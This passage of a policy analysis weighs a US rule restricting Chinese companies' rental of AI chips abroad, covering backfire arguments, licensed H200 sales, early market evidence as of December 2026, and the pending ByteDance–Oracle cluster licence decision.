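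A ban might speed up China's effort to develop its own AI chips. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025) argues that cutting China off from American chips pushes it to develop its own more effectively, and Noah Tan raises the same concern about cloud access. Losing rentals would give companies such as ByteDance a stronger reason to buy unfamiliar Chinese chips and rewrite their software to run on them. But Beijing has wanted an independent chip industry for years and has already banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centers, so a ban is more likely to bring forward purchases of Chinese chips than to change the government's plans.

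Licensed sales of Nvidia chips could move more work into China than smuggling does. The committee cites reports that more than 400,000 H200s could reach leading Chinese AI companies under the policy of January 2026. Those chips would provide about two fifths as much computing power as Chinese companies rent abroad. Washington would then be restricting chips that an operator in Malaysia could switch off while approving others for buildings that only Beijing controls. Beijing has shown only limited interest in buying the H200s, so the final number may be much lower.

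### What the first weeks can show

By 5 December 2026, the rule had been in force for just over two weeks. Operators already above the limit have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, so most of the large rentals can keep running for now. Nearly all the evidence so far concerns new chips and new contracts.

The evidence slightly favours the view that a ban reduces total Chinese computing power. Chips meant for Chinese tenants were going to other buyers, their rents were falling, and the same kind of chip was becoming more expensive in China. If Chinese companies could easily replace rented computing power, they would have less reason to rush to rent it, and buyers in China would have less reason to pay five times the American price for chips. There is no evidence yet of a large cluster moving from Southeast Asia to China.

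But none of this shows what companies are giving up. It would support keeping rentals if ByteDance moved its most important training run to China and cut back on less important work, and it would support a ban if the company had to train a smaller model or release it much later. Developers train models for months before releasing them, so models released in early 2027 will mostly reflect the computing power available before the rule. Evidence of delays may not appear until late 2027.

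The ByteDance and Oracle cluster will probably provide the most useful evidence before then, because of its size. If BIS licenses it on condition that Oracle cuts off dangerous work when asked, much of the control that defenders of rentals want to preserve will remain. If BIS refuses, Oracle will have to find new customers for several hundred thousand chips, and ByteDance will have to decide which work to move and which to abandon.
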